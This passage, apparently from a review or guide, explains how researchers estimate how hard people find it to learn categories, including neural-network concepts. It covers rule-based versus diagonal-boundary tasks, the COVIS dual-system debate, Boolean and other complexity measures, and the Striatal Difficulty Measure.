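### Choosing features and spotting the wrong ones

For a few dozen items, a researcher can ask people directly how similar the items in each pair are. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so larger sets call for a network fitted to human ratings or for ratings from a model, checked against human judgements of new images. Fitting a single weight for each of the network's units distorts its space less than allowing the units to be mixed freely, but usually matches human judgements less well.

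The judgements should also be collected on the kind of images the learners will see, from people with similar experience. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that similarity has no single definition, and cites earlier work in which distances matched human judgements well once the dimensions were weighted to suit the context. People who rate rocks mixed with animals, for example, may overlook differences between rocks that matter when they see only rocks.

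Distances alone are not enough if the next step needs features that people can recognise. Researchers can also extract separate dimensions from odd-one-out choices. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study that extracted 66 dimensions from language models' choices. Many were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related".

The labels people give a network's features can be misleading. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) derived 68 dimensions from human choices and 70 from those of an image network. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while more of the network's concerned how things look or mixed the two. One of the network's dimensions seemed to stand for animals, but it was also high for cages and mesh and very low for some animals. A researcher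 who labelled it "animal" would be calculating how hard it is to learn a different category from the network's. To catch this error, researchers have to look at images across a feature's whole range of activation, including those where the label and the activation disagree.

Another warning sign is a pair of items with identical descriptions that the network puts in different categories. At least one feature is then missing, so no rule stated in the existing features can be right. If people often confuse items with very different descriptions, the descriptions probably include differences people don't notice. If people quickly learn a category that looks complicated when described in these features, they may be using a feature that the researcher left out, such as whether two squares match.

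## Deciding whether people could state the rule

After describing a concept in features people perceive, a researcher decides whether people could put its rule into words. The answer determines which measure of difficulty to use and affects whether someone who learns the concept will be able to explain it to others.

### Two ways to divide striped discs

The standard example uses discs filled with light and dark bars. The bars vary in width and tilt from disc to disc, so each disc can be plotted as a point on a graph with width on the horizontal axis and tilt on the vertical axis. Each category usually contains hundreds of discs.

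In a rule-based task, the best strategy is a simple rule that people can put into words. In the simplest version, a vertical line divides the graph, so discs with wide bars belong to A, discs with narrow bars belong to B, and tilt is irrelevant.

In an information-integration task, the best strategy is to combine two or more dimensions before deciding, and people find that strategy hard or impossible to describe. Here a diagonal line divides the graph, so the width the bars need for a disc to belong to A depends on their tilt.

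The diagonal categories are the vertical ones rotated by 45 degrees, so the distances between the discs are the same in both tasks. *Dissociations between rule-based and information-integration categorization are not caused by differences* (Ashby, Smith and Rosedahl, 2019) reports that people nevertheless learn the vertical version much faster. The advantage lasts for at least a few thousand trials, after which people reach the same high accuracy on both.

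A rule-based task can involve more than one dimension. "Wide and steeply tilted" is a rule because the learner can judge width and tilt separately and join the two judgements with "and". Ashby and Valentin (2017), in *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning*, treat these separate decisions as the defining property of rule-based tasks. On the graph, the boundary of such a rule has only horizontal and vertical pieces. A staircase of small pieces could approximate a diagonal, but each step adds conditions, and the rule soon becomes too long to use.

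### Why the diagonal is hard to put into words

The diagonal rule is short when written as a formula. A disc belongs to A when *x* > *y*, where *x* is the width of the bars and *y* is their tilt, both on suitable scales. But people have no common unit for comparing width and tilt.

A diagonal boundary doesn't always cause this problem. If the items were rectangles that varied in height and width, the same formula would mean "wider than it is tall", which anyone can say and check. A researcher can't tell from the graph alone whether people could state a rule, because that also depends on whether people can compare the two dimensions, or see the comparison as a feature in itself, as they do when they notice that two squares match.

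Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, tested whether people could use the diagonal rule if they were told it. Fifty-eight students sorted striped discs for 600 trials, some learning a rule with two conditions and others a diagonal category. About half of each group heard the best strategy beforehand and saw a reminder after every mistake. In the first task, they were told to answer A if the lines were "thick and tilted", and in the diagonal task, if they were "more thick than tilted".

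| Task | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Thick and tilted | 82% | 65% |
| More thick than tilted | 80% | 80% |

In the last 50 trials, instructions helped with the two-condition rule but made no detectable difference to the diagonal. Each group had only 13 to 16 people because the pandemic cut the experiment short, but the effect on the two-condition rule was large.

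People who had to find the two-condition rule themselves did worse than people learning the diagonal. The tasks weren't perfectly matched, since the gap between the categories was narrower for the two-condition rule. But only three of the 13 uninstructed students were using a rule of the right form by the end, compared with 13 of the 14 who had been told the rule. So a concept may have a rule that people can state and use but are unlikely to discover from examples. For a machine concept like this, a researcher who knows the rule should tell people what it is.

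### COVIS

In 1998, Gregory Ashby and three colleagues proposed the best-known explanation of the difference between the two tasks. They called it COVIS, for "competition between verbal and implicit systems". According to the theory, people learn categories in two ways, which depend on different parts of the brain and run at the same time.

In the explicit system, the learner looks for a rule:

1. The learner picks a candidate, usually a noticeable rule about one dimension, such as "A if the bars are wide".
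2. They hold it in working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind at once, and use it to answer.
3. If the feedback shows that the rule is failing, they drop it and turn their attention to another one. They also have to remember which rules they have already rejected.
4. The search ends when a rule works well enough or the learner gives up.

The procedural system uses no rules. The learner gradually learns to associate each region of the graph with a response, much as people learn a motor skill. When an answer is right, a burst of dopamine strengthens the brain connections that were active when the person gave it. This activity fades within seconds, so feedback has to come quickly. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* (Valentin, Maddox and Ashby, 2014) summarises experiments in which people learned diagonal categories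 best when feedback came after half a second, and very poorly when it took 2.5 seconds or longer.

The two systems compete to control each response. The explicit system has the advantage at first and keeps it as long as its rules work. In a diagonal task, no simple rule works for long, so the procedural system should take over. A person who learned this way would have no rule to report.

### Evidence for two systems

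COVIS implies that some conditions should interfere with one task and not the other. Psychologists call such a result a dissociation, and Ashby and his colleagues count between 25 and 30 of them. Among the best known is the effect of delayed feedback. *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, 2003) compared immediate feedback with delays of 2.5, 5 and 10 seconds. The delay lowered accuracy in the diagonal task and led more people to use simple rules instead, but it didn't affect accuracy in the rule-based task.

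In *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, Smith, Boomer and colleagues (2014) withheld feedback until people had answered six items. People then heard one sound for each correct answer, followed by a different sound for each mistake, so they knew how many answers were wrong but not which ones. They could still learn a rule about one dimension, but the researchers found that they could no longer learn categories separated by a diagonal boundary.

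Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same items, rectangles of dots that varied in size and density (*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, 2025). Deferring the feedback reduced accuracy on the last 100 of 600 trials from 82% to 71% in the diagonal task. In the one-dimension task, accuracy was 85% without the deferral and 84% with it.

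Burdening a person's memory should have the opposite effect, because only the explicit system needs working memory. Ashby and colleagues cite three studies in which a second task that used working memory interfered more with learning a one-dimension rule than with learning a diagonal. Maddox, Ashby and colleagues (2004), in *Disrupting feedback processing interferes with rule-based but not information-integration category learning*, found the same pattern when people took a short memory test right after each answer.

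### The case against two systems

Critics think one learning system may be enough to explain the results. Their most direct objection is that the two tasks differ in more than whether people can state the rule. The vertical task depends on one dimension and the diagonal task on two, so the diagonal task may be harder, and performance on harder tasks may suffer more under bad conditions.

To separate the two explanations, Mike Le Pelley, Ben Newell and Robert Nosofsky (2019) added a task whose rule had two conditions, one on the length of a line and one on its orientation. People can easily state such a rule, but deferred feedback harmed learning of it about as much as it harmed learning of the diagonal categories. Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009) had already found, in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, that delayed feedback could also harm rule-based learning if the task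 made heavy demands on working memory.

A dissociation may also arise when performance on both tasks depends on a single quantity, such as how much a person has learned. If accuracy on the easy task is near its maximum, losing some of that learning will barely affect it, but could considerably lower accuracy on the harder task. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, argue for a stricter test. They plot accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other, with one point for each stage or condition of the experiment. If a single quantity determines performance on both tasks, the points should all fall on one rising curve.

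They applied the test to an earlier finding that swapping the two response keys after training disturbs diagonal learners more than rule learners. The points fell close to a single curve, so two systems weren't needed to explain the finding.

In their first experiment, delayed feedback produced the dissociation even under the stricter test. A pattern filled the screen between the response and the feedback. But when they replaced it with a fixed pattern that looked less like the items, the dissociation disappeared. Nothing in COVIS explains why the pattern should matter, because the delay was still there.

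Critics have also challenged the memory results. Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2018), in *Due process in dual process*, report that Newell, John Dunn and Michael Kalish repeated one of the experiments that used a concurrent memory task, and the effect disappeared when they excluded people who hadn't learned the categories. Roger Stanton and Nosofsky re-examined the finding that giving people less time to process feedback harms only rule-based learning. That effect disappeared when they made the items in the two tasks equally hard to tell apart.

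There is also some doubt about whether people in diagonal tasks learn without rules. In a 2015 experiment, Charlotte Edmunds and her colleagues asked learners to describe what they had been doing. Many whose answers seemed to fit a diagonal boundary reported using a rule. *Due process in dual process* shows how this could happen. The researchers simulated people who followed only rules, then picked 21 for each of the four conditions in Smith and colleagues' deferred-feedback experiment, closely reproducing the original accuracy scores. The standard analysis labelled 16 of the 21 in the diagonal task with immediate feedback as diagonal learners, although all of them were using a two-condition rule. Because the researchers selected the simulated people to match the results, this doesn't show that the real participants used rules, only that the published analysis could not exclude that possibility.

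### The reply, and what remains

In 2019, Ashby, Smith and Rosedahl answered the objection that the diagonal task is simply harder. They argued that if it were, some measure of difficulty should show it. They tried 13 measures from psychology and machine learning, and trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on both tasks. Ten of the 14 results were the same for the two tasks. Only two measures rated the diagonal task as harder, and these explained 2% and 18% of the differences in accuracy across 17 other sets of results.

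They also cited cases in which the diagonal isn't harder. Pigeons and rats learn the vertical and diagonal categories at the same rate. When colour patches vary in brightness and saturation, people do worst with a boundary that depends on saturation alone. Pressure to perform well harms rule-based learning but can improve diagonal learning, which would be odd if the diagonal task were just harder.

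This is a good argument against the idea that difficulty lies in the categories alone, but a less convincing one against a single learning system. ALCOVE, the exemplar model from the experiment with colours, has only one learning process. It can still predict that the vertical task is easier, because a learner can give more weight to bar width and ignore tilt. It would also predict that this advantage disappears with colours, whose dimensions people can't easily separate.

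The animal results are harder to dismiss, since the researchers who tested the rats concluded that they attended to the relevant dimension but didn't consistently use rules. But macaques and capuchin monkeys, like people, learn the vertical categories faster, so the advantage can't depend on language. Ashby and his colleagues concede that they haven't ruled out a single measure of difficulty.

The 2025 experiments by Edmunds and colleagues raise problems for both positions. After replicating the original result, they compared the diagonal with a two-condition rule, using lines in one experiment and the dot rectangles in two others. The table gives accuracy on the last 100 trials, excluding people who failed to learn.

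| Items and task | Immediate feedback | Deferred feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, both tasks together | 82% | 71% |
| Dots, two-condition rule, first experiment | 76% | 72% |
| Dots, two-condition rule, second experiment | 75% | 72% |
| Dots, diagonal, first experiment | 84% | 70% |
| Dots, diagonal, second experiment | 82% | 70% |

With lines, deferred feedback harmed performance on both tasks equally, as Le Pelley and his colleagues had found. With dots, it harmed performance on the diagonal task more, as COVIS predicts, even though both tasks had two relevant dimensions. COVIS doesn't explain why the effect depended on the items. The difficulty account doesn't explain the greater harm to the diagonal task, since people had found it no harder than the rule task when feedback was immediate.

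All the scores with deferred feedback were between 70% and 72%. A rule about one dimension gives about 75% correct answers in a typical diagonal task, so many people in the deferred conditions may have used such a rule, whatever they were supposed to learn. If so, the dot results differ mainly in how much better people did with immediate feedback. This is a guess, because the researchers did not analyse individual strategies. They doubted that the usual method could identify them.

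The number of learning systems remains unsettled. The reported dissociations are weaker evidence for two systems than their number suggests, because many of them depend on the comparison task or the items. It is well established that people quickly learn a rule about one separable dimension, even when feedback comes late. Whichever theory is right, somebody teaching a concept with two or more relevant dimensions should give feedback on each answer within about a second.

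### Recognising without being able to explain

Whether category learning uses one system or two, people who have learned a diagonal category may be unable to explain it. In the experiment by Rosedahl and colleagues, people who learned the diagonal without instructions got 80% of the discs right, and hearing the rule would not have helped them. Ashby and Valentin cite expert radiologists, who need years of training to recognise tumours on X-rays and can only partly describe how they do it. According to COVIS, such people have no rule to report. On a single-system account, they may rely on remembered cases or on a rule too complicated to put into words.

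The distinction matters for machine concepts because a network can easily trade one property off against another. Suppose a network feature responds to images of glossy, round objects, and extra gloss can make up for a less round shape. This is a diagonal category in terms of the properties people see. People might learn to recognise its members with practice, but a written description such as "glossy, round things" would leave out the trade-off. This is an inference from experiments with discs, lines and dots.

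Before teaching people a network's concept, a researcher can estimate how much a statable rule would miss by finding the best rule made of one or two separate decisions and counting how many items it classifies the same way as the network. If the rule matches the network on 98% of items, the concept is rule-based for most purposes. If it matches on 75% and a weighted combination of the same features matches on 98%, people will probably have to learn the concept from examples.

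Even then, an imperfect rule may be worth teaching. Rosedahl and colleagues describe a rule for mammograms that recommends further examination if a cubic centimetre of tissue contains five or more calcifications. A beginner who follows it does better than chance but much worse than an expert, whose judgement also depends on the calcifications' shapes and sizes. They suggest that beginners could start with the rule and learn the rest through practice.

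### Checking what a learner has learned

The simplest check is to ask people afterwards how they decided. Morgan and Johansen, for instance, sorted their participants' descriptions into groups such as the best rule, a poorer rule, remembered items, prototypes and no rule. The answers can be vague, as when somebody says "big ones are A" without saying how big. People may also invent a rule because the question seems to demand one. A useful further check is therefore to apply the reported rule to all the items and see how often it gives the person's answers.

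Researchers can also infer the strategy from the answers themselves, by fitting several possible boundaries to each learner's responses. The usual candidates are a rule about one dimension, a rule with two conditions, a diagonal and random guessing. For a single straight boundary, the model assumes that

P(answer A) = Φ(*h*/σ),

where *h* is how far the item lies on the A side of the boundary, σ is the amount of noise in the person's perception, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. For a vertical boundary at width *c*, *h* is *x* − *c*. An item on the boundary has an even chance of either answer, and the answers become more predictable further away.

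A boundary with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better, so researchers penalise the extra ones. The most common score is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable values, *n* the number of responses and *L* the probability of those responses under the fitted model. The lowest score wins. With 100 responses, each extra value adds about 4.6 points.

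This method makes serious mistakes. In simulations by Edmunds and colleagues, it correctly identified only 48% of simulated people who used a two-condition rule in a diagonal task, and misclassified 38% of them as diagonal learners. In the vertical task, it misclassified 98% of simulated diagonal learners as people using a one-dimension rule. This happens because a steep diagonal can separate the two categories just as a vertical line does, and responses to the training items then can't show which line a person used.

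Testing people on new items from the empty parts of the graph helps identify their strategies, because different strategies give different answers there. Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, trained 62 students to sort lines into four categories with diagonal boundaries. The test that followed included 125 lines from the corners and centre of the graph, which belonged to no category. The students saw only "Okay" after classifying these, so they had no feedback to learn from. Using these answers and 27 possible strategies, the researchers could confidently identify 48% of the students as having combined the dimensions. With the standard analysis, which uses fewer strategies and only the training items, the figure would have been 89%.

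For a machine concept, the network can also label such test items, so the researcher can see where a learner's boundary differs from the network's. If a learner states a rule, the researcher can give it to new people before they start training. If these people do no better than people who start without the rule, it was probably not what the first learner was using, or it left out something that can't easily be put into words.

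## Computing the complexity of a rule

If people could put a concept's rule into words, a researcher can use the rule's length to estimate how hard the concept is to learn. Every category has many correct rules, so researchers measure the shortest one. For example, "square" and "black and square, or white and square" pick out the same items, but the longer rule mentions colour unnecessarily. The Boolean complexity of a category is the number of feature mentions in the shortest formula that picks it out using only "and", "or" and "not". "Not white" counts as one mention, and a feature that appears twice counts twice.

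The idea goes back to Ulric Neisser and Paul Weene, who suggested in 1962 that people find a category harder to learn when its shortest description is longer. In *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013), Goodwin and Johnson-Laird point out that this proposal did not explain the order of the six types. Research on the subject faded after the mid-1960s, and psychologists did not test the idea on a wide range of categories until 2000.

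### Feldman's experiment

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) taught people 41 kinds of category. The categories covered every possible structure with three or four two-valued features and two, three or four members, including the six types. The items were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number.

All the amoebas appeared on the screen at once, with the members of an invented species in the upper half and the others in the lower half. The 215 participants studied them for 10, 15 or 20 seconds, depending on the size of the smaller group. They then saw every amoeba again, one at a time, and said whether it belonged to the species. The experiment therefore measured what people remembered after a short look. This may differ from the number of trials they would need to learn a category in the standard task, where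 people guess and get feedback.

The two groups are the same size in the six types. Feldman tested two versions of each of the other 35 structures, one with the smaller group as the species and one with the larger, which made 76 versions including the six types. Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose, and people did better when the smaller group was the species. Together, the two factors explained 50% of the variance in accuracy. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attribute almost 20% to the choice of group, which leaves about 30% for complexity.

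People learn "white and square" more easily than "white or square", although both rules have two mentions. The choice of group may also explain this difference. Both rules have the same structure, because each separates one combination of the two features from the other three. They differ only in which side people have to call the category. The same difference may explain why "if white then square" is harder than "white and square". "White if and only if square" is harder still because it needs four mentions.

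### The six types worked out

Listing the members of any of the six types takes 12 mentions, because each of the four members has three features. Feldman shortened these lists by factoring, much as one rewrites *ab* + *ac* as *a*(*b* + *c*) in algebra. Type I has one mention, "square". Type II has four, "(square and black) or (triangle and white)". For the other types, he gave these formulas:

| Type | Feldman's formula | Mentions |
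|---|---|---|
| III | (square and not (white and small)) or (triangle and black and small) | 6 |
| IV | (square and not (white and small)) or (triangle and black and large) | 6 |
| V | (square and not (white and small)) or (triangle and white and small) | 6 |
| VI | (square and ((black and large) or (white and small))) or (triangle and ((black and small) or (white and large))) | 10 |

The values 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 match the classic order of difficulty, including the tie between types III, IV and V. But two of the formulas are not the shortest possible.

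The members of type III are the large black square, the small black square, the large white square and the small black triangle. "Square and large" covers the two large squares, and "black and small" covers the other two members. Neither covers anything outside the category, so the formula "(square and large) or (black and small)" is correct. It has four mentions instead of six.

Type IV includes the large black triangle but not the small black one. "Square and (black or large)" covers the three squares in the category, and "black and large" adds the triangle. The full formula, "(square and (black or large)) or (black and large)", has five mentions. Types V and VI have no shorter formulas, so the correct values for types I to VI are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10.

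*A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts* (Vigo, 2006) reported shorter formulas for the six types than Feldman had found. Vigo's method drew on the Quine–McCluskey procedure, which merges combinations that differ in only one feature. For example, the large black square and the large white square become "large square". *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (Vigo, 2009) reported that the published values were too high for nine of the 41 structures.

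With the correct values, types II and III tie, so Boolean complexity no longer predicts the classic order, but the overall fit hardly changes. Vigo found that the original values explained 45% of the variance across the 41 structures and the corrected ones 42%, when the smaller group was treated as the category in structures with groups of unequal size. Both sets of values explain about 95% of the variance in the six average error rates from the Indiana experiment, mainly because both put type I well below the other types and type VI well above them. The correction therefore matters most for categories of intermediate difficulty, whose order also depends on the materials and instructions.

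### Rules people use that are not the shortest

The longer formulas may have given the right order because they resemble the rules people use. Feldman's formulas for types III, IV and V all amount to a one-feature rule with two exceptions: "squares, except the small white one, plus one particular triangle".

In 2007, Daniel Lafond and colleagues rechecked a larger catalogue of 253 structures that Feldman had published, and revised the complexity of 148 of them. They also ran experiments in which people used rules that were longer than necessary. They explained this with RULEX, a model in which learners try simple rules first and then store exceptions. Someone who has noticed that "squares" works for six of the eight items may add exceptions to that rule instead of looking for a shorter rule that covers all eight.

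Goodwin and Johnson-Laird ran an experiment in which people learned which positions of three switches turned on a light. Only 2% of the descriptions people gave were the shortest possible using "and", "or" and "not", and the length of the shortest correct formula did not predict how hard a problem was. Many people used other expressions, such as "in the same position". One problem that should have been difficult according to every theory was easy because people could say that the light came on when the switches were all on or all off. With only "and", "or" and "not", that rule has to mention switches six times.

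### How the choice of operators changes the result

Words such as "and" and "or" are called operators in logic. Logic doesn't determine which operators are basic, and choosing different ones can change which category has the shorter rule. If the formulas can also include exclusive-or ("one or the other, but not both"), Type II becomes "square or white, but not both", with two mentions. Type V becomes "square, or white and small, but not both", with three. Type VI also needs only three, because its members are the items for which an odd number of the statements "square", "white" and "small" are true.

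| Type | With and, or, not | With exclusive-or as well |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 2 |
| III | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 5 | 5 |
| V | 6 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 3 |

Adding exclusive-or makes type II look easier than type III, as in the classic order. But it also makes type VI look easier than types III and IV, although people usually find type VI the hardest. The share of variance explained in the Indiana error rates falls from about 95% to 19%. Counting mentions therefore predicts difficulty poorly if exclusive-or adds no more complexity than "and".

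To find out which operators people use, researchers need a model of how a learner chooses between rules. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008), proposed one called Rational Rules. The learner's confidence in a rule depends on its length and on how well it fits the examples:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × *e*^(−*b* × errors)

P(rule) is the learner's confidence in the rule before seeing any examples, and it falls roughly exponentially as the rule gets longer. "Errors" is the number of examples the rule gets wrong, and *b* sets how much each error counts against it. A short rule with one error can therefore be more probable than a long rule with none, until further examples show that the error was not due to chance. The learner can also divide their confidence between several rules, so the model can predict graded answers even though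 each rule gives a definite one. Goodman and colleagues found that the model's predictions agreed well with people's judgements in several well-known experiments, and with new judgements about categories with seven features.

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used an extended version of this model to compare sets of operators. They ran an online experiment in which 1,596 people learned the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy". On each of 25 trials, people saw one to five objects that varied in shape, colour and size, and said which were wudsy. The right answers then stayed on the screen. Anyone who got an item wrong had to wait five seconds before going on.

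There were 108 possible meanings, such as "circle and blue" and "the same shape as a blue object". For each meaning, the researchers had two sequences of examples. They fit the model, including how readily a learner would use each operator, to people's answers on one sequence and tested its predictions on the other. The table shows some of the results for meanings that need only ordinary logical operators.

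| Operators in the model | Variance explained in individual answers | In average difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| and, or, not, if–then, if and only if | 88% | 60% |
| and, or, not, if and only if | 88% | 64% |
| and, or, not | 87% | 70% |
| only "not both" | 84% | 61% |
| none, so only single features | 54% | 14% |

"Not both" is enough to build every other operator, but the formulas are long. For example, "A or B" takes four mentions of A and B instead of two. Piantadosi and colleagues found that a model limited to this operator predicted people's answers reliably less well than the model with all five operators in the top row.

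The comparison between the top row and plain "and", "or" and "not" is less clear. The larger set predicted individual answers better on the researchers' main measure, but a statistical test found no reliable difference. The smaller set is a reasonable default for estimating the difficulty of a machine concept, because average difficulty is what matters there and the smaller set explained more of its variance.

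The preference for short rules mattered more than the exact operators. When the researchers kept all five operators but removed this preference, the explained share of the variance in average difficulty fell from 60% to 6%.

The model can include "if and only if", which is exclusive-or with the answers reversed, without making it as easy to use as "and". Piantadosi and colleagues note that the operators they added improved the predictions even though the fitted model rarely used them. Rare use is plausible, because people learned "circle or blue" more easily than "circle or blue, but not both". A measure that allows exclusive-or should probably count it as more complex than "and" or "or".

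Other meanings in the experiment depended on the rest of the shapes on the screen, such as "one of the largest" or "there is another object of the same shape". Across all 108 meanings, adding operators for "there exists", "for all" and "at most one" raised the variance explained in individual answers from 58% to 66%. Adding operators for statements about properties, such as "there is some colour that all the objects share", made the predictions worse. If a network feature depends on how the objects in a picture relate to one another, a formula that describes each object separately may be far too long, or there may be no such formula.

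### Other measures of complexity

Another limitation of Boolean complexity is that it needs features with two values. In 2006, Feldman published an alternative that also works for features with three or more values, such as a color that can be red, yellow or blue. It measures complexity by the laws that all members of a category obey. In type II, for example, no black item is a triangle and no white item is a square, so each law involves two features. In type VI, every law involves all three features, as in "no large black item is a triangle".

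The measure, called algebraic complexity, adds up the laws and gives more weight to those that involve more features. With three two-valued features, a law counts as −0.5 if it involves one feature, 0 if it involves two and 0.5 if it involves three. *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features* (Aitkin and Feldman, 2006) tested a version of the measure with 14 students and nine items that combined three colours with three shapes. Accuracy fell as complexity rose, but complexity explained only 6% of the variance for categories that split the items into groups of three and six, and 11% for those that split them into groups of four and five. These figures are low partly because the analysis used each student's scores separately, so the variance included differences between students.

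Vigo took a different approach and asked how much of a category stays the same when one feature changes. If every large item in type II becomes small and every small item becomes large, all four members are still in the category. If the squares and triangles change places, none of them are. The structural complexity of a category with *p* members is

Ψ = *p* / (1 + √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² + *v*₃² + …)),

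where *v*ᵢ is the share of members that stay in the category when feature *i* changes. For type II the shares are 0, 0 and 1, so Ψ = 4/2 = 2. For type III they are all one half, which gives 4/1.87, or 2.14. Squaring the shares favours type II, because one completely irrelevant feature counts for more than three that are partly irrelevant. The number of members also makes a difference, so the formula gives "white or square" a higher value than "white and square" without a separate correction.

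Goodwin and Johnson-Laird instead count the possibilities a person has to keep in mind, which they call mental models. A learner starts with one model for each member of the category and drops any feature that makes no difference. For example, if a disease occurs with fever and a rash, whether or not the patient has a headache, two models reduce to one, "fever and rash". The more models remain, the harder the category should be to learn.

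| Type | Shortest formula | Algebraic complexity | Structural complexity | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | −0.50 | 1.66 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| III | 4 | 0.00 | 2.14 | 2 |
| IV | 5 | 0.00 | 2.14 | 3 |
| V | 6 | 0.50 | 2.34 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4 |

All four measures rank type I first and type VI last, but only Vigo's ranks type II ahead of type III. This ordering helps only when learners can ignore an irrelevant feature.

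Across all 76 versions from Feldman's amoeba experiment, the number of mental models explained 57% of the variance in accuracy, algebraic complexity about 50% and structural complexity 42%. Vigo reports 64% for structural complexity on the 41 structures that remain when versions with the larger group as the species are excluded. These figures all come from one dataset, so the ranking of the measures could change with another task. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also found that mental models and algebraic complexity each explained some variance that the other did not.

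### Calculating the complexity of a machine concept

Nobody has shown that any of these measures predicts how quickly people learn concepts taken from networks. A researcher who wants to try Boolean complexity could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the features before looking for a rule, using what people perceive. Record the cut-off used to turn a continuous feature such as size into "large" and "small", because moving it may change the formula.
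2. Fix the operators. "And", "or" and "not" are the best starting point for estimating average difficulty.
3. Search for the shortest formula that reproduces the network's categories. With four two-valued features there are only 65,536 possible categories, so a computer can find the exact answer by listing all the categories with one mention, then all those with two, and so on. With six features there are about 18 quintillion, so the researcher has to use an approximate method and report the result as an upper limit. If some combinations of features never occur, the formula may put them on either side.
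4. Repeat the search while allowing the formula to misclassify, say, 2% or 5% of the items. A few odd cases can make the exact formula very long even when people would do well with a short one.
5. Note whether the learner has to pick out the smaller or the larger group.
6. Repeat the calculation with other operators and report which comparisons change.

Suppose the features of a photograph are whether it was taken outdoors, whether it shows an animal and whether it shows a person. The complexity of three possible concepts would be:

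| Concept | With and, or, not | With exclusive-or as well |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, with an animal or a person or both | 3 | 3 |
| An animal or a person, but not both | 4 | 2 |
| Outdoors with an animal, or indoors with a person | 4 | 4 |

"Outdoors, with an animal or a person or both" has a shorter formula than "outdoors with an animal, or indoors with a person" under both sets of operators, so the researcher can tentatively predict that people will learn the first rule faster. "An animal or a person, but not both" has either the shortest formula of the three or one tied for the longest, depending on whether exclusive-or counts as a single operator. The researcher should therefore not rank it until people have tried to learn it.

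## Estimating difficulty when no rule can be stated

Researchers can't calculate the Boolean complexity of a category with a diagonal boundary, such as "more thick than tilted". For information-integration tasks like this, they need a measure based on how similar the items look. Rosedahl and Ashby (2019) proposed one, the Striatal Difficulty Measure, in *A Difficulty Predictor for Perceptual Category Learning*. They derived it from the procedural system in COVIS and named it after the striatum, the brain region where that system is thought to learn.

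### The formula

A category should be hard to learn if its members look like members of the other category and unlike one another. To put a number on this, the researcher first calculates the similarity of every pair of items:

similarity = exp(−*d*²/γ)

Here *d* is the perceived distance between the two items, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical items have a similarity of 1. If γ is 20, items 3 units apart have a similarity of 0.64, items 5 units apart 0.29, and items 10 units apart less than 0.01. Increasing a gap from 3 units to 5 therefore lowers similarity a lot, while increasing it from 10 to 12 barely changes it.

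The researcher then adds up the similarities of all pairs from different categories, *S*_B, and of all pairs from the same category, *S*_W. The difficulty is the ratio of the two sums:

Striatal Difficulty Measure = *S*_B / *S*_W

The ratio is close to 0 for categories that are far apart and close to 1 for large categories that overlap completely. Small categories can give values above 1 because the formula doesn't pair an item with itself. For example, two categories of four items each have 16 pairs between them but only 12 within them.

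The only adjustable number is γ, which stands for how imprecisely people perceive the items. A larger γ makes distant items count as more alike. The measure therefore implies that a category is harder to learn if an experimenter covers the items with visual noise or shrinks all the differences between them.

### Why exemplar theory gives the same formula

In the striatal model, many cells in the visual part of the brain each respond most strongly to one item and more weakly to similar ones. Each cell connects to a unit for category A and a unit for category B. When the learner correctly answers A, the connections from the active cells to the A unit grow stronger. After enough practice, the strength of the connection from an item's cell to the A unit is proportional to the item's summed similarity to all the A items the learner has seen.

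Exemplar theory uses the same sums. If *S*_A(*k*) is the summed similarity of item *k* to the remembered members of A, and *S*_B(*k*) its summed similarity to those of B, then a learner with no bias towards either answer will choose A with probability

P(A) = *S*_A(*k*) / (*S*_A(*k*) + *S*_B(*k*)).

In exemplar theory, the learner gets the sums by comparing the item with stored memories on every trial, whereas in the striatal model the connections already hold the sums and the learner retrieves no memories.

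In *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, Ashby and Rosedahl (2017) proved that the theories make identical predictions under five assumptions. Some are biologically implausible, such as the assumption that people learn nothing from their mistakes. But when they dropped four of the five and simulated extended practice on four kinds of category, the predictions still agreed closely, sharing 95.5% to 99.9% of their variance. The measure's success is therefore not evidence that people have two learning systems, because a single-system theorist could have derived the same measure.

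### The test against twelve other measures

Rosedahl and Ashby compared their measure with 12 others using published results for 17 category structures. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that the measure ranked the structures in the same order as people's error rates.

| Items | Structures | People's error rates | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar charts of three medical test results | 5 | 13.5–32.1% | 0.90 |
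| Simple shapes (the six types) | 6 | 1.0–14.3% | 0.58 |
| Rectangles, or circles with a line inside | 3, with curved boundaries | 14–35% | 1.00 |
| Striped discs | 3, with different gaps between categories | 1–47% | 1.00 |

The striped discs were an easy test, because any measure that accounts for the gap between categories ranks them correctly. With the medical charts, the measure's only mistake was to swap two structures whose error rates were 32.1% and 30.0%, a difference that may not be real.

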